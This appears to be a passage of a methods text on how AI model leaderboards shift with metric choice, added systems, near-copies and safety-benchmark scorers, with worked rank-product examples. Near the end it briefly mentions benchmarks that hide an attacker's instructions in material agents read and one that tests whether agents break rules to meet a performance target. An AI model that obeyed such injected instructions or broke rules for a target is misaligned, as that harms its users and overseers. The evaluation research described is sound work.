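Some leaderboards stay almost the same when their metrics change. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 AI models use software tools to answer financial questions, and ranked them by the average of nine metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 came first, and it stays first when any one metric is removed. Tau never falls below 0.974, which means that at most one of the 78 pairs of models changes places. Replacing the mean with the median, or giving groups of metrics equal weight, also swapped only one pair.

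*FinTrace* averages scores, but its published results are detailed enough to calculate a rank product. Claude Opus 4.6 is first on six of the nine metrics and never lower than fifth, which gives it 37.5 (it ties for second place on one metric, for a rank of 2.5). The runner-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6, has 7,680. Here is how that lead compares with the others in this section:

| Winner | Number of competitors | Runner-up's product divided by the winner's | Protection that the lead guarantees |
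|---|---|---|---|
| Ginés López | 7 | 1.07 | None |
| System A | 5 | 1.28 | None |
| Garnbret | 8 | 9 | Any one metric added or removed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 205 | Any two metrics added or removed |

The number of metrics matters too. Each discipline in Tokyo was a third of the evidence, while each metric in *FinTrace* is a ninth.

But six of the nine metrics come from a single AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which graded the same records of each model's work. If the judge were biased toward certain models, removing one of the six would leave the bias in the other five. Cao and colleagues therefore repeated the grading with a judge from another company, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed first, and tau with the original ranking was 0.949.

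Removing all six of the judge's metrics has a much larger effect. This leaves three that a program can calculate: choosing the right tools, taking few steps and not repeating a call. On these three, the rank product puts Qwen-3.5-9B first with 13 and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 15. Qwen-3.5-9B is the worst of the 13 models at choosing tools and comes last overall, but it has perfect scores for few steps and no repetition because it hardly does anything. Averaging the three scores still puts Claude Opus 4.6 ahead, 0.94 to 0.70, because the average reflects how badly Qwen-3.5-9B chooses tools. These three metrics alone are not a sound basis for ranking models, since none of them measures whether the answer is right. Still, the example shows that a lead can survive any two changes to the metric set and yet depend on one family of metrics.

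Stability also depends on which changes the evaluator tries. In *OpenMHC*, Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026) compare models on phone and smartwatch data in three parts: predicting health and behavior, filling in missing data, and forecasting the next day. They tried 27 combinations of reference model and limits on extreme results, and the winner and the top three stayed the same in every one. In the prediction part, they also replaced the accuracy measure on all 13 yes-or-no tasks and left out up to eight tasks with rare outcomes, again without changing the winner or the top three.

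These changes are fairly small, because each keeps the same part of the benchmark and most of its tasks. Moving to another part is a larger change, and it does affect the winner. A version of Chronos-2 comes first in forecasting but seventh of eight in prediction, where LSM-2 comes first. Schuetz and colleagues sensibly rank the parts separately. Their checks are good evidence that LSM-2 is the best of these models at prediction, but not that it would win at other tasks.

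### When the metrics themselves are faulty

A ranking can also be unstable because some of its metrics are too easy or too noisy to separate the systems. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, found both problems in the Japanese benchmark JF-ICR. Four AI models read 253 exchanges between companies and investors and judged on a five-point scale how firmly each company committed itself. The study then scored their answers with five metrics.

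One metric gave full credit to answers that were off by one point. A model could score 0.91 on it by always giving the most common answer, which left little room for better models to score higher. Another metric was accuracy on a model's worst category. The rarest category had only two examples, so one answer could change the score by 0.5.

Chang and colleagues measured how much the ranking changed from one metric to another, on a scale where 0 means the same order and 1 means the reverse. The average was 0.280 with all five metrics and 0.193 without the two that could not separate these models reliably. Average agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, rose from 0.44 to 0.61. Those two metrics therefore accounted for about 31% of the apparent sensitivity to the choice of metric.

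The winner was more stable than these averages suggest. Removing any single metric left Claude Sonnet 4.6 in first place under all three combining rules tested. Only third and fourth place switched, and the differences among the lower three models were not statistically significant. The largest source of instability was the wording of the instructions, which a test of the metric set alone would have missed. Rewording them changed the rankings more than changing the metrics did, with an average of 0.474 on the same scale.

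An error in the evaluation software can do even more damage. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods for predicting the effects of turning down a gene. It scored each method on the 50 most strongly affected genes, then on larger sets of up to 4,000. With the Precision metric, the winner on the largest set differed from the winner on the top 50 in 86.7% of evaluations, compared with at most 33.3% for the three other metrics.

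The difference led them to an error. Many methods make one prediction per experiment, and the software copied this prediction to match the number of real cells. A statistical test then treated the copies as independent evidence. In a comparison with 100 untreated cells, 100 copies multiply the test statistic by about 7.62 without adding any information. As a result, the software counted tiny predicted effects as significant, and Precision scored methods on long lists of genes that should not have been included. For their own comparison, Panagopoulos and colleagues used small numbers of genes, where the error has little influence.

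A winner may change easily for at least three reasons: the top systems may be nearly equal, they may be good at different things, or a metric may be broken. More data can help separate nearly equal systems. If the systems have different strengths, no amount of data will produce one right order, so the evaluator has to decide which strengths matter. A broken metric needs to be fixed or removed, regardless of which system benefits.

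### Choosing metrics after seeing the results

All of these tests are much less informative if the evaluator chose the metrics after seeing the results. Anyone who has the invented table can make any of the five systems win. B wins if science knowledge is dropped. C wins on M1, M3, M4 and M6, with a rank product of 18 against 24 for B and 25 for A, and the evaluator could defend that set by arguing that M2 duplicates M1 and that bias is a matter of fairness rather than safety. D wins on honesty and bias, and E wins on compliance with harmless requests and science knowledge. A reader who sees only the published set and the reasons for it cannot tell whether the evaluator first tried another set and dropped it because the wrong system won.

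Selection also makes chance results look convincing. Suppose A's developer publishes only M1, M2 and M6. A is first on all three, and the p-value for three firsts among five systems is 1/125 = 0.008, compared with 0.16 for the full table. But 0.008 is valid only if the developer chose those three metrics beforehand. A system with random ranks on six metrics comes first on at least three of them about 10% of the time, and a developer who picks its best three metrics can then always show three first places. The correct p-value for metrics picked this way is therefore about 0.10, some 12 times as high.

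Finding a single metric on which a system ranks first is even easier. Under the same assumptions, it has a 74% chance of ranking first on at least one of six metrics and a 99% chance on at least one of 20.

In the results that Gul and Bhat collected for another data set, FB15k-237, the winner depends on the metric. The model DualE is first of 20 on the average position of the right answer and on how often that answer is among its top ten guesses. ConvKB is first on how often its first guess is right and on a measure that gives more credit the higher the right answer appears. The developers of either model could report only the two metrics on which it is first and truthfully claim first place on both. Gul and Bhat warn that such conflicts make selective reporting possible.

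Some late changes are legitimate, because people often discover a bad metric only when they see its results. Chang and colleagues set their rule for excluding metrics before they ranked the models. To pass, a metric needed at least 50 examples and differences between models at least as large as its noise. Always giving the most common answer also had to score at least 15% of the scale below the maximum. They published the results both with and without the metrics that failed. The Arc Institute noticed during its contest that average error had stopped mattering, but thought it unfair to change the scoring drastically at that point, so it kept the announced ranking and added the Generalist Prize.

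Panagopoulos and colleagues found their error after the fact, but their reason for distrusting Precision does not depend on which method wins, since anyone can check how copying a prediction affects the test. The argument for dropping bias from the invented table is weaker because, even if it is sincere, the same person could have argued the opposite if C had done well on bias.

Fixing the metrics in advance prevents this kind of selection, but it does not make the winner depend any less on which metrics are included. Climbing's international federation began multiplying ranks in April 2018, more than three years before the Tokyo final. Nobody could have picked the rule to suit that day's results, but Ginés López's gold medal still depended on including speed.

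## How adding or removing a system changes the order

The winner can also depend on which other systems are in the table. Removing system C from the invented leaderboard moves B ahead of A, even though their test results haven't changed. A ranking method satisfies *independence of irrelevant alternatives* if adding or removing a third system never changes the order of two others. The rank product doesn't satisfy it, and neither does any other sensible method that turns ranks into a single consistent order.

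### Removing one system

To remove a system, the evaluator deletes its row and ranks the rest again. On each metric, every system that was behind it moves up one place. These are the rank products after each possible removal:

| System removed | A | B | C | D | E | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 96 | 288 | 720 | 2000 | A |
| A | – | 16 | 54 | 288 | 768 | B |
| B | 32 | – | 72 | 144 | 576 | A |
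| C | 48 | 32 | – | 216 | 576 | B |
| D | 32 | 48 | 162 | – | 768 | A |
| E | 48 | 48 | 192 | 432 | – | A and B tie |

C ranked ahead of A on two metrics and ahead of B on two, so removing C moves each of them up one place on two metrics. A goes from fifth to fourth on M3 and M4, and each move cuts its rank product by a fifth. B goes from second to first on M4, which halves its product, and from third to second on M6, which cuts the remainder by a third. Under the rank sum, both would improve by two points, and B's lead would stay at three points.

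Adding a system has the opposite effect. On each metric where the new system ranks ahead of an existing one, the existing system's rank goes from r to r + 1, which multiplies its product of ranks by (r + 1)/r. This factor is largest when r is small, so systems near the top of a metric lose the most.

Even a useless system can therefore change which system wins. Suppose a sixth system refuses every request, and comes first on jailbreak resistance (M1) and refusal of harmful requests (M2) but last on the other four metrics. A drops from first to second on M1 and M2, which quadruples its product to 300. B drops from second to third on both, which raises its product only to 216, so B wins, even though the added system comes fifth of six.

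Adding a sixth system that was best at everything would also reverse A and B. Each existing system's rank number would go up by one on every metric, giving A a rank product of 1,152 and B 972. Adding a system that was worst at everything would not change the order, because the other systems would keep their ranks. *How should we score athletes and candidates* (Kondratev, Ianovski and Nesterov, 2019) proves that a positional rule is safe in both cases only if the gaps between the points for neighboring places are equal, or grow or shrink by a constant ratio. The rank sum passes because its gaps are equal. The rank product fails because its gaps are 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and so on, which do not have a constant ratio.

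Under any positional rule, removing a competitor can change how the others are ranked. Kondratev and colleagues cite a theorem by Peter Fishburn that if each place earns more points than the next, then for some results, removing one competitor completely reverses the order of the rest.

### A medal that depended on the fifth-placed climber

The women's climbing final at the 2018 Youth Olympics used the rank product, with six finalists. Nguyen and colleagues removed each of them in turn and ranked the rest again. The most interesting case is Elena Krasovskaia, who came fifth:

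| Climber | Speed | Bouldering | Lead | Rank product | Without Krasovskaia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettner | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 12 |
| Lukan | 6 | 1 | 3 | 18 | 15 |
| Lammer | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 16 |
| Meul | 4 | 5 | 1 | 20 | 15 |
| Krasovskaia | 2 | 6 | 4 | 48 | – |
| Nakamura | 5 | 2 | 6 | 60 | 40 |

Hannah Meul came fourth. Without Krasovskaia, Meul would have tied with Vita Lukan on 15 and taken second place because she finished ahead of Lukan in two of the three disciplines. The same tie-break fits both ties in the real final. Laura Lammer would have lost the bronze medal. This assumes that the other climbers would have finished in the same order in speed, which is uncertain because speed was a knockout contest.

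Removing one climber changed the order of the others in three of six cases in the final and in 14 of 21 in the qualification round. Sandra Lettner would still have won gold whichever rival was removed, though in two cases only on the tie-break. In the Tokyo men's final, however, removing the runner-up, Coleman, would have lifted Mickaël Mawem from fifth to first.

Such changes can be more reasonable than they look. Kondratev and colleagues describe a women's biathlon title that Kaisa Mäkäräinen won by 348 points to Darya Domracheva's 347. Four years later, officials disqualified the athlete in tenth place, Ekaterina Glazyrina, for doping. This moved Domracheva up from 13th to 12th in one race, which tied her with Mäkäräinen on 348 points and put her ahead on the tie-break, the number of races won. But Glazyrina had beaten Domracheva once and had never beaten Mäkäräinen, so her results showed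 a small difference between the two.

With ranks alone, the only sign of how far apart two AI systems are on a metric is the number of systems between them. On M4, B is second and A is fifth, with D and E in between, which suggests a fairly large gap in honesty. This is reasonable evidence if D and E are independent products. If they are two versions of one model, they are closer to one data point than two, and the gap looks larger than the evidence warrants.

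### Near-copies

A developer can exploit this by entering several versions of one model. Suppose a near-copy ranks just behind its original on every metric:

| Near-copies added | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 96 | A |
| One of B | 144 | 96 | B |
| One of A | 75 | 288 | A |
| One of A and one of B | 144 | 288 | A |
| One of D | 144 | 144 | A and B tie |
| Two of D | 245 | 192 | B |

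Adding a copy of B pushes A from fifth to sixth on M3 and M4 and from third to fourth on M5. B's ranks don't change, because the copy always ranks behind it. Adding a copy of A hurts B even more, because B is second on two of the metrics where A is first. If both developers kept adding copies at the same rate, A's lead would grow toward a factor of 8, because copies of B cannot push A out of its three first places.

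B's developer could also win without entering anything under its own name. Two near-copies of D are enough, although D comes nowhere near winning.

A version of a system that is slightly worse on every metric, such as a smaller model with the same training, can help its developer more than an exact copy. Small random differences in the scores would put an exact copy ahead of its original about half the time. If each metric were a coin toss between B and its copy, one of the two would win outright only 6% of the time and tie with A 16% of the time. A would win the rest of the time, because B and its copy would take good places from each other. Adding an exact copy is less risky for A's developer, because one of the pair would win 91% of the time and tie with B otherwise.

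*Similar Models, Broken Odds*, a 2026 study, describes a related effect when AI judges choose among three answers from AI models. The study replaced an unrelated answer with a near-copy of one of the other two. For every judge, this raised the odds of choosing the other original answer relative to the copied one.

Another reason for companies to enter many variants is that each one gives them an extra chance to be lucky. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. When they wrote, the first-place model would beat the 20th-place model only 58% of the time, so a little noise could move a model several places. They called the extra chance the "lottery ticket" effect and proved that, under fairly general conditions, it makes entering copies of a model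 worthwhile. Small test sets would add similar noise to a safety leaderboard.

Arena does not use the rank product. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength ξ and assumes that people prefer A to B with probability

e^(ξA) / (e^(ξA) + e^(ξB))

The strengths are chosen to best fit all the votes, so votes between two other models can affect the order of A and B. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested how much copies matter in *Leaderboard Hacking*, using about 100,000 past votes on 55 models. For each model, they found the model whose copies would raise its rank the most, then added ten copies with the same voting record as the original. One model rose from 19th place to fourth, though most gains were between one and seven places.

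Ordinary releases have smaller effects. When Fleisig and colleagues compared rankings with and without a whole family of models, such as all the Claude models, other models moved by up to four places. Removing the same number of votes at random reproduced only part of this movement. A company's large product range can therefore affect the order of its rivals even if nobody is cheating.

### Arrow's theorem

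Choosing a better formula cannot fully solve the problem. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three candidates, no method of combining voters' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of rankings and always produces a consistent order, without cycles.
- If every voter puts A ahead of B, the result does too.
- No single voter always decides the result.
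- The order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B.

The last condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies the theorem to AI benchmarks by treating models as candidates and tasks as voters. The theorem covers every benchmark that combines rankings rather than scores.

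The rank product meets the first three conditions, so it must fail the fourth. It always gives an order, possibly with ties. A system that is ahead of another on every metric has a lower product, and no single metric always decides the order. Pairwise majority meets the fourth condition but fails the first because it can produce cycles.

Zhang and Hardt illustrate the failure with three models and nine tasks. The models finish in the order 1, 2, 3 on four tasks; 2, 3, 1 on three; and 3, 1, 2 on two. Models 1 and 2 tie by mean win rate. When a fourth model, in effect a near-copy of model 2, joins directly behind it on every task, model 2 takes the lead. The winner by rank product, where lower is better, also changes. Model 1 scores 108 to model 2's 144 before the fourth model joins, and 256 to 144 afterwards.

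### Disagreement between metrics makes a ranking less stable

If A is ahead of B on every metric, no newcomer can reverse them under the rank product. A reversal requires metrics that disagree, so a leaderboard that covers very different behaviors is more exposed. To measure this, Zhang and Hardt define the *diversity* of a benchmark with k tasks and n models as

1 − 12S / (k² × (n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank sum and the average rank sum. Diversity is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and 1 if all the rank sums are equal. The invented systems have rank sums of 16, 13, 17, 20 and 24, so S is 70 and diversity is 0.81. Six random rankings would average 0.83, so the invented metrics agree hardly more than chance would produce.

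Their second measure, *sensitivity*, captures the worst case. They rank the top fifth of the models on their own, then search the remaining models for the set that changes this order most when added. Across eleven benchmarks that rank by mean win rate, sensitivity rose with diversity, with a correlation of 0.61 when they counted reversed pairs and 0.50 when they used the largest move by any one model. In over half of the benchmarks, at least one model could move by at least half the length of the top group.

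That is sometimes less serious than it sounds. Seven of the eleven benchmarks had only 26 models, so the top fifth was about five models and half its length was two places. The search also picked the newcomers that would disrupt the ranking most, whereas real ones are added for other reasons. Still, someone who wanted to manipulate the ranking could run the same search.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for both kinds of failure in HELM MMLU, Stanford's results for 23 language models on 57 exam subjects. They first looked for cycles under pairwise majority and found at least one in 51 of the subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each on two of the three metrics (accuracy, speed and brevity).

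They then took the 15 most accurate models in each subject, ranked them by average rank on the same three metrics, and added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least one pair among the original 15 changed order. In world history, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth but left the top two unchanged.

Both counts use loose criteria. A subject counted as cyclic if any three of six metrics produced a cycle among any three models, and a single reversed pair out of 105 counted as a flip. Some of the differences are also trivial. In the formal logic example, the brevity metric separates answers that average 1.00, 1.17 and 2.00 bytes. Gordienko and colleagues used average rank, so their 44 is not an estimate for the rank product. The rank product can flip when average rank does not, as it does when C leaves the invented table.

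### When the trouble disappears

Arrow's theorem assumes that any combination of rankings can occur. Gordienko and colleagues describe three patterns under which pairwise majority always gives a consistent order, the first two for an odd number of metrics:

- *Single-peaked:* the systems can stand in a line, for example from small to large, so that each metric has a favorite and ranks systems lower the further they are from it on either side.
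- *Group-separable:* any three or more systems split into two groups, and each metric puts one whole group above the other.
- *Near-consensus:* any two metrics disagree on at most one pair of systems.

At least one pattern held in all 57 subjects for 46.5% of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics tested. Combinations fit more often when their metrics agreed. When all the metrics measured accuracy, 99% of combinations were single-peaked in every subject, compared with 33% when speed or brevity was included. Adding models had the opposite effect. With three metrics, the share of single-peaked cases fell from 93% for three models to 23% for nine. A safety leaderboard is therefore unlikely to fit such a pattern if it has many systems and refusing harmful requests conflicts with answering harmless ones.

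Adding or removing a system can change the rank product's winner even when the metrics follow these patterns. Suppose three metrics rank the systems A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. These rankings are single-peaked when the systems are placed in the order A, B, C. Without C, A wins with a product of 4 to B's 8. Adding C raises A's product to 9 and leaves B's at 8, so B wins. Pairwise majority puts A ahead of B by three metrics to two in both cases.

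When none of the patterns holds, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether pairwise majority still gives a consistent order and, if not, whether one system beats all the others. Of 80 data sets that compare simpler prediction programs, only four fit a pattern, but 40 had a consistent order and another 21 had a program that beat all the others. If no system beats all the others, the evaluator can publish a shortlist: the smallest group in which every system beats every system outside the group.

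The invented table fits none of the patterns, and its shortlist of A, B, C and D barely narrows the choice. If the science knowledge metric is removed, B beats each other system on at least three of the remaining five metrics. A new system might beat B, but adding it could not put A, C, D or E ahead of B in these comparisons.

### Possible remedies

An evaluator who wants to keep using ranks could rank each system against a *fixed reference field*. A system's rank on a metric is one more than the number of reference systems ahead of it, so adding new systems or near-copies cannot change any other system's rank. If all five invented systems are permanent references, A keeps its 75 and B keeps its 96 no matter which systems are added.

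The drawback is that the choice of references can determine which system wins. With only C, D and E as references, B wins with a rank product of 16 to A's 32. References also become outdated. Once every new system beats all of them on a metric, the new systems all rank first on it and the metric no longer separates them. The evaluator then has to choose new references, which may change the order even if the systems themselves have not changed.

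Allowing one entry per developer keeps a developer's near-copies out of the ranking, and Fleisig and colleagues also recommend limiting similar submissions. But a clinic may want the small version that runs on its own computers, and would lose the information it needs. A developer could also test ten versions privately and enter the one that happened to score best. Other companies could still enter lightly modified copies of an open model. The evaluator can easily recover some of the lost information by ranking each extra version against the other developers' main entries and listing it separately, without letting it change their ranks.

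Hays and colleagues propose a different rule for Arena, under which developers may enter as many models as they like but must rank their own. If the votes contradict a developer's ranking, all the models involved get the lowest score among them. They prove that the possible gain from copying then shrinks toward zero as the number of votes grows. The rule mainly removes the benefit of having more chances at a high score by luck. It would not stop a near-copy of B from pushing A down under the rank product, because that happens even when every score is exact.

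A different combining rule can also reduce the effect of copies. According to *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), a voting rule called Ranked Pairs keeps the same winner when copies join a standard election. Fleisig and colleagues tried giving more weight to wins by strong models, an approach similar to the Dowdall rule. The largest gain from copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. In the invented table, A's three first places are worth 3 points under the Dowdall rule and B's total is 2.83, so no number of near-copies of B could put B ahead of A. However, the Dowdall rule favors specialists even more than the rank product does.

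*Absolute scores* remove the dependence on other systems completely. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of the decathlon, where an athlete's points depend only on their own times, distances and heights. An average of test scores works the same way, but it brings back the problems of different units and unequal spread that ranks avoid.

Averages are also sensitive to changes that should not matter. Zhang and Hardt calculated the effect of making part of a test's answer key random. This keeps the models' expected order on that test the same but shrinks the gaps between their scores, which reduces the test's influence on the average. On OpenLLM, a benchmark with six tasks and 100 models, the worst such change moved one model about 45 places, even with at least half of every answer key intact.

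Evaluators must also fix the scale in advance. Many rescale each metric so that the best system in the table scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Adding a system with a new best or worst score then changes the rescaled scores of other systems, so the order of A and B can again depend on a third system.

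## How far safety benchmarks agree on the order of AI systems

Changing the metric set can reorder two systems only if the metrics rank them differently, and safety benchmarks disagree more than capability benchmarks do. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) labeled 56 benchmarks by concept and compared how benchmarks with the same label ranked the same models. Capability benchmarks agreed consistently, but for refusal, safety detection and bias, many of the Spearman correlations were near zero or negative, so two tests of bias could rank the same models in unrelated orders.

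Two good benchmarks may cover different sides of a concept like bias, so low agreement doesn't make a benchmark bad. This is a problem for tools that judge benchmarks by agreement, such as the AI Alliance's *SafetyBAT Leaderboard*, which rates safety benchmarks by how closely they match an aggregate of many others. A test of a danger that the others ignore could rate poorly there, even if it is the test an evaluator most needs.

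Agreement can be very high when only the questions change. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a test of safety, security and privacy, uses a panel of AI models to steer the writing of its questions. New questions generated with a stronger panel left the tested models in almost the same order, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.97. Benchmarks also differ in how they score the answers, and this affects agreement a lot.

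### Questions and scorers

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) separates the effect of a benchmark's questions from the effect of its *scorer*, meaning the AI judge together with its instructions, scale and cutoff. It uses five benchmarks of harmful requests that all take their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies. Thirteen open models answered every question once, and all five scorers judged every answer. This gave 25 combinations of questions and scorer, only five of which are benchmarks as published. Because the answers are identical, any difference between scorers on the same questions must come from the scorers.

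The differences were huge. These are the results for one set of answers, to the questions from ForbiddenQuestions:

| Scorer | What it counts as unsafe | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Almost any answer to the question | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A clear violation of the usage policy | 29% |
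| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

Many of the disputed answers are explanations. If a user asks how surveillance cameras can reveal private information, a model may explain the general idea without giving any steps. Some scorers penalize that explanation, while others penalize an answer only if it gives steps.

A model's unsafe rate varied by a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when only the scorer changed, compared with 9.9 points when only the questions changed. The scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. The questions also affect how much the scorers disagree. Scorers disagreed most about answers to questions from HarmEval, which used a toxicity filter to select offensive wording. They disagreed much less on StrongREJECT, whose questions ask for specific facts that a judge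 can check.

These figures overstate the problem for a ranking, because a scorer that is equally harsh on every model changes no ranks. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also ranked the models under each combination, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it gave them nearly the same scores. Gemma-2 was always among the three safest, and two models altered to stop them refusing requests were always among the four least safe. The middle of the ranking was much less stable. WiroAI-Finance, a model adapted for finance, moved by as many as nine places, and two other specialized models moved by six. The results do not show how much of this movement came from the scorers and how much from the questions.

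Agreement also depends on the type of harm. For each type, Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated how well different benchmarks agreed on the order of the models. They compared this with how well the ranking for that harm matched the rankings for other harms within a single benchmark. If the benchmarks really measure the harm, the first correlation should be higher:

| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
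|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

A model's rank on privacy therefore depends more on the choice of benchmark than on anything specific to privacy. In the right-hand column, the rankings for different harms within one benchmark are so similar that they nearly form a single metric family. An evaluator who took the rank product of ten harms from the same benchmark would count much the same result ten times.

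### Ambiguous answers from small models

A scorer also needs a rule for answers that are neither harmful nor a refusal. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, studied 26 small models, with at most 4 billion parameters, on five sets of tests. On most of the tests, an AI judge gave each answer 1 for safe, 0 for harmful or 0.5 for ambiguous. Small models often produce off-topic or nonsensical text, which is usually labelled ambiguous. For OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, released in 2019, 86% of HarmBench answers were labelled ambiguous, and the model clearly refused only 13% of the requests.

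The tests had different winners. StableLM 2 came first on AirBench, which covers risks named in regulations and company policies. Qwen 2.5-1.5B came first on SALAD-Bench, a broad collection of unsafe requests, and Gemma 2-2B came first on HarmBench. The printed scores for these three tests are detailed enough to calculate rank correlations, which show that the rankings partly agree. The Spearman correlation is 0.72 between AirBench and HarmBench, 0.56 between SALAD-Bench and HarmBench, and 0.32 between AirBench and SALAD-Bench.

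Shaik and colleagues did not use the rank product, but it can be calculated from their scores. Qwen 2.5-1.5B has the lowest, and so best, rank product at 6, compared with 12 for Gemma 2-2B. Removing SALAD-Bench puts Gemma first, with 2 to Qwen's 6, while removing either of the other tests leaves Qwen first.

The treatment of ambiguous answers matters far more. Repeating the calculation with ambiguous answers counted as fully harmful or fully safe gives these results:

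| Ambiguous answers count as | Winner by rank product | Qwen 2.5-1.5B | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Qwen 2.5-1.5B | 1st | 18th |
| Half safe | Qwen 2.5-1.5B | 1st | 11th |
| Safe | GPT-2 Small and OPT-125M (tie) | 9th | Joint 1st |

Under the last rule, the two smallest models in the study win. The printed scores have only two decimals, so exact scores might put another model first, but Qwen would still be well behind. A model that can't produce a coherent answer is unlikely to help a criminal, but it is also useless to a clinic, and a more capable version would probably not be harmless.

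Ambiguous labels follow patterns. Shaik and colleagues trained programs to predict which labels would be ambiguous from features of the questions, answers and models. The programs reached a balanced accuracy of 77% on AirBench and 79% on HarmBench, where guessing would give 50%. Models trained to follow instructions got fewer ambiguous labels, so the score partly measures whether a model writes well enough for its safety to be judged.

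Adding a second judge did not stop the HarmBench ranking from depending on how the ambiguous label was counted. In a comparison covering 16 of the models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B gave the same label to 75% of answers on HarmBench and 81% on SimpleSafetyTests. Most of their disagreements on HarmBench involved the ambiguous label. Changing how that label was counted made a model's rank vary by an average of 7.4 places with GPT-4o's labels and 4.5 with Llama's. On SimpleSafetyTests, the rank varied by only about one place with either judge, although for 11% of answers one judge chose safe and the other chose harmful.

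Shaik and colleagues suggest publishing the share of ambiguous answers and multiplying each score by the share of clear ones. This adjustment cuts GPT-2 Small's HarmBench score from 0.56 to 0.08. It is a useful warning, but a low adjusted score can mean that a model is either dangerous or incoherent. Publishing the shares of harmful, ambiguous and safe answers separately avoids that confusion.

### Twenty commercial models in ten domains

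*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested commercial models in May and June 2025, using software from Contreras's own company, Aymara AI. The software generated 25 prompts from each of ten written safety policies, and an AI judge marked every answer as safe or unsafe. After Contreras removed prompts that the judge had scored inconsistently, 226 remained. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 had the highest average safety score, 86.2%, and Cohere's Command R had the lowest, 52.4%.

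No provider led in every domain. Twelve models had perfect scores on misinformation, where even Command R got 90.9%. The average score on privacy and impersonation was only 24.3%, and none of the six best models overall answered even half of those prompts safely.

Part of the reason may be the policy itself. One prompt asked for song lyrics presented as coming from Adele's next album. Amazon's Nova Premier wrote lyrics but added that they were original, which the judge accepted. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro presented its lyrics as a leak and failed. Contreras notes that developers may deliberately allow such requests because they regard them as creative or satirical.

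Claude Haiku 3.5 had the best privacy score of any model at 45.5%, which works out to 10 of 22 prompts. A rank product would therefore give Haiku rank 1, alone or tied, on a test where more than half of its answers were unsafe.

Contreras found no statistically significant difference between any two models. But the test treated differences between domains as noise, even though every model faced the same ten domains and some were much harder than others. The published averages and standard deviations can be used to redo the test with those differences removed. The F statistic, which compares variation between models with the remaining noise, then rises from 1.68 to about 6.5. By this calculation, two models' averages must be roughly 21 points apart to differ significantly. Haiku leads about the bottom six models by that much, but not the other 13, so its first place is not secure.

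### Recalculated rankings of AI agents

The studies of AI agents cover more capable models. Two of them report enough scores to calculate rank products, though neither does so.

Wang and colleagues give scores for the same 18 models on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. With specificity as the R-Judge metric, OpenAI's o3-mini has the lowest rank product, 28, followed by Amazon's Nova-Lite with 50 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano with 78. Removing R-Judge puts GPT-4.1-nano first. Removing AgentHarm does too, with a product of 6 against the runner-up's 7. Removing InjecAgent keeps o3-mini first.

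Changing a formula has an equally large effect, even though the models' answers stay the same. Replacing specificity with balanced accuracy, which also rewards catching unsafe records, puts Nova-Lite first with a score of 50 and moves o3-mini down to fourth with 182.

How well two benchmarks seem to agree can also depend on which models an evaluator tests. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge's specificity and AgentHarm across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. About a quarter of random groups of seven from the same 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so a study of a few models can easily find a trade-off that isn't there.

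Tests of similar behavior can agree well. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test, both of which score compliance with harmful requests. An evaluator could reasonably treat them as one metric family.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on four tests. Two are again AgentHarm and InjecAgent. The others are AgentDojo, which like InjecAgent hides an attacker's instructions in material that the agent reads, and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target.

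Li and colleagues measured agreement with *Kendall's W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. It equals one minus Zhang and Hardt's diversity measure. For the 11 models with complete results, they report a W of 0.10. Recalculating it from the rounded scores, with the usual correction for ties, gives 0.19. Four random rankings would have an average W of 0.25, so by either figure the tests agreed no better than chance.

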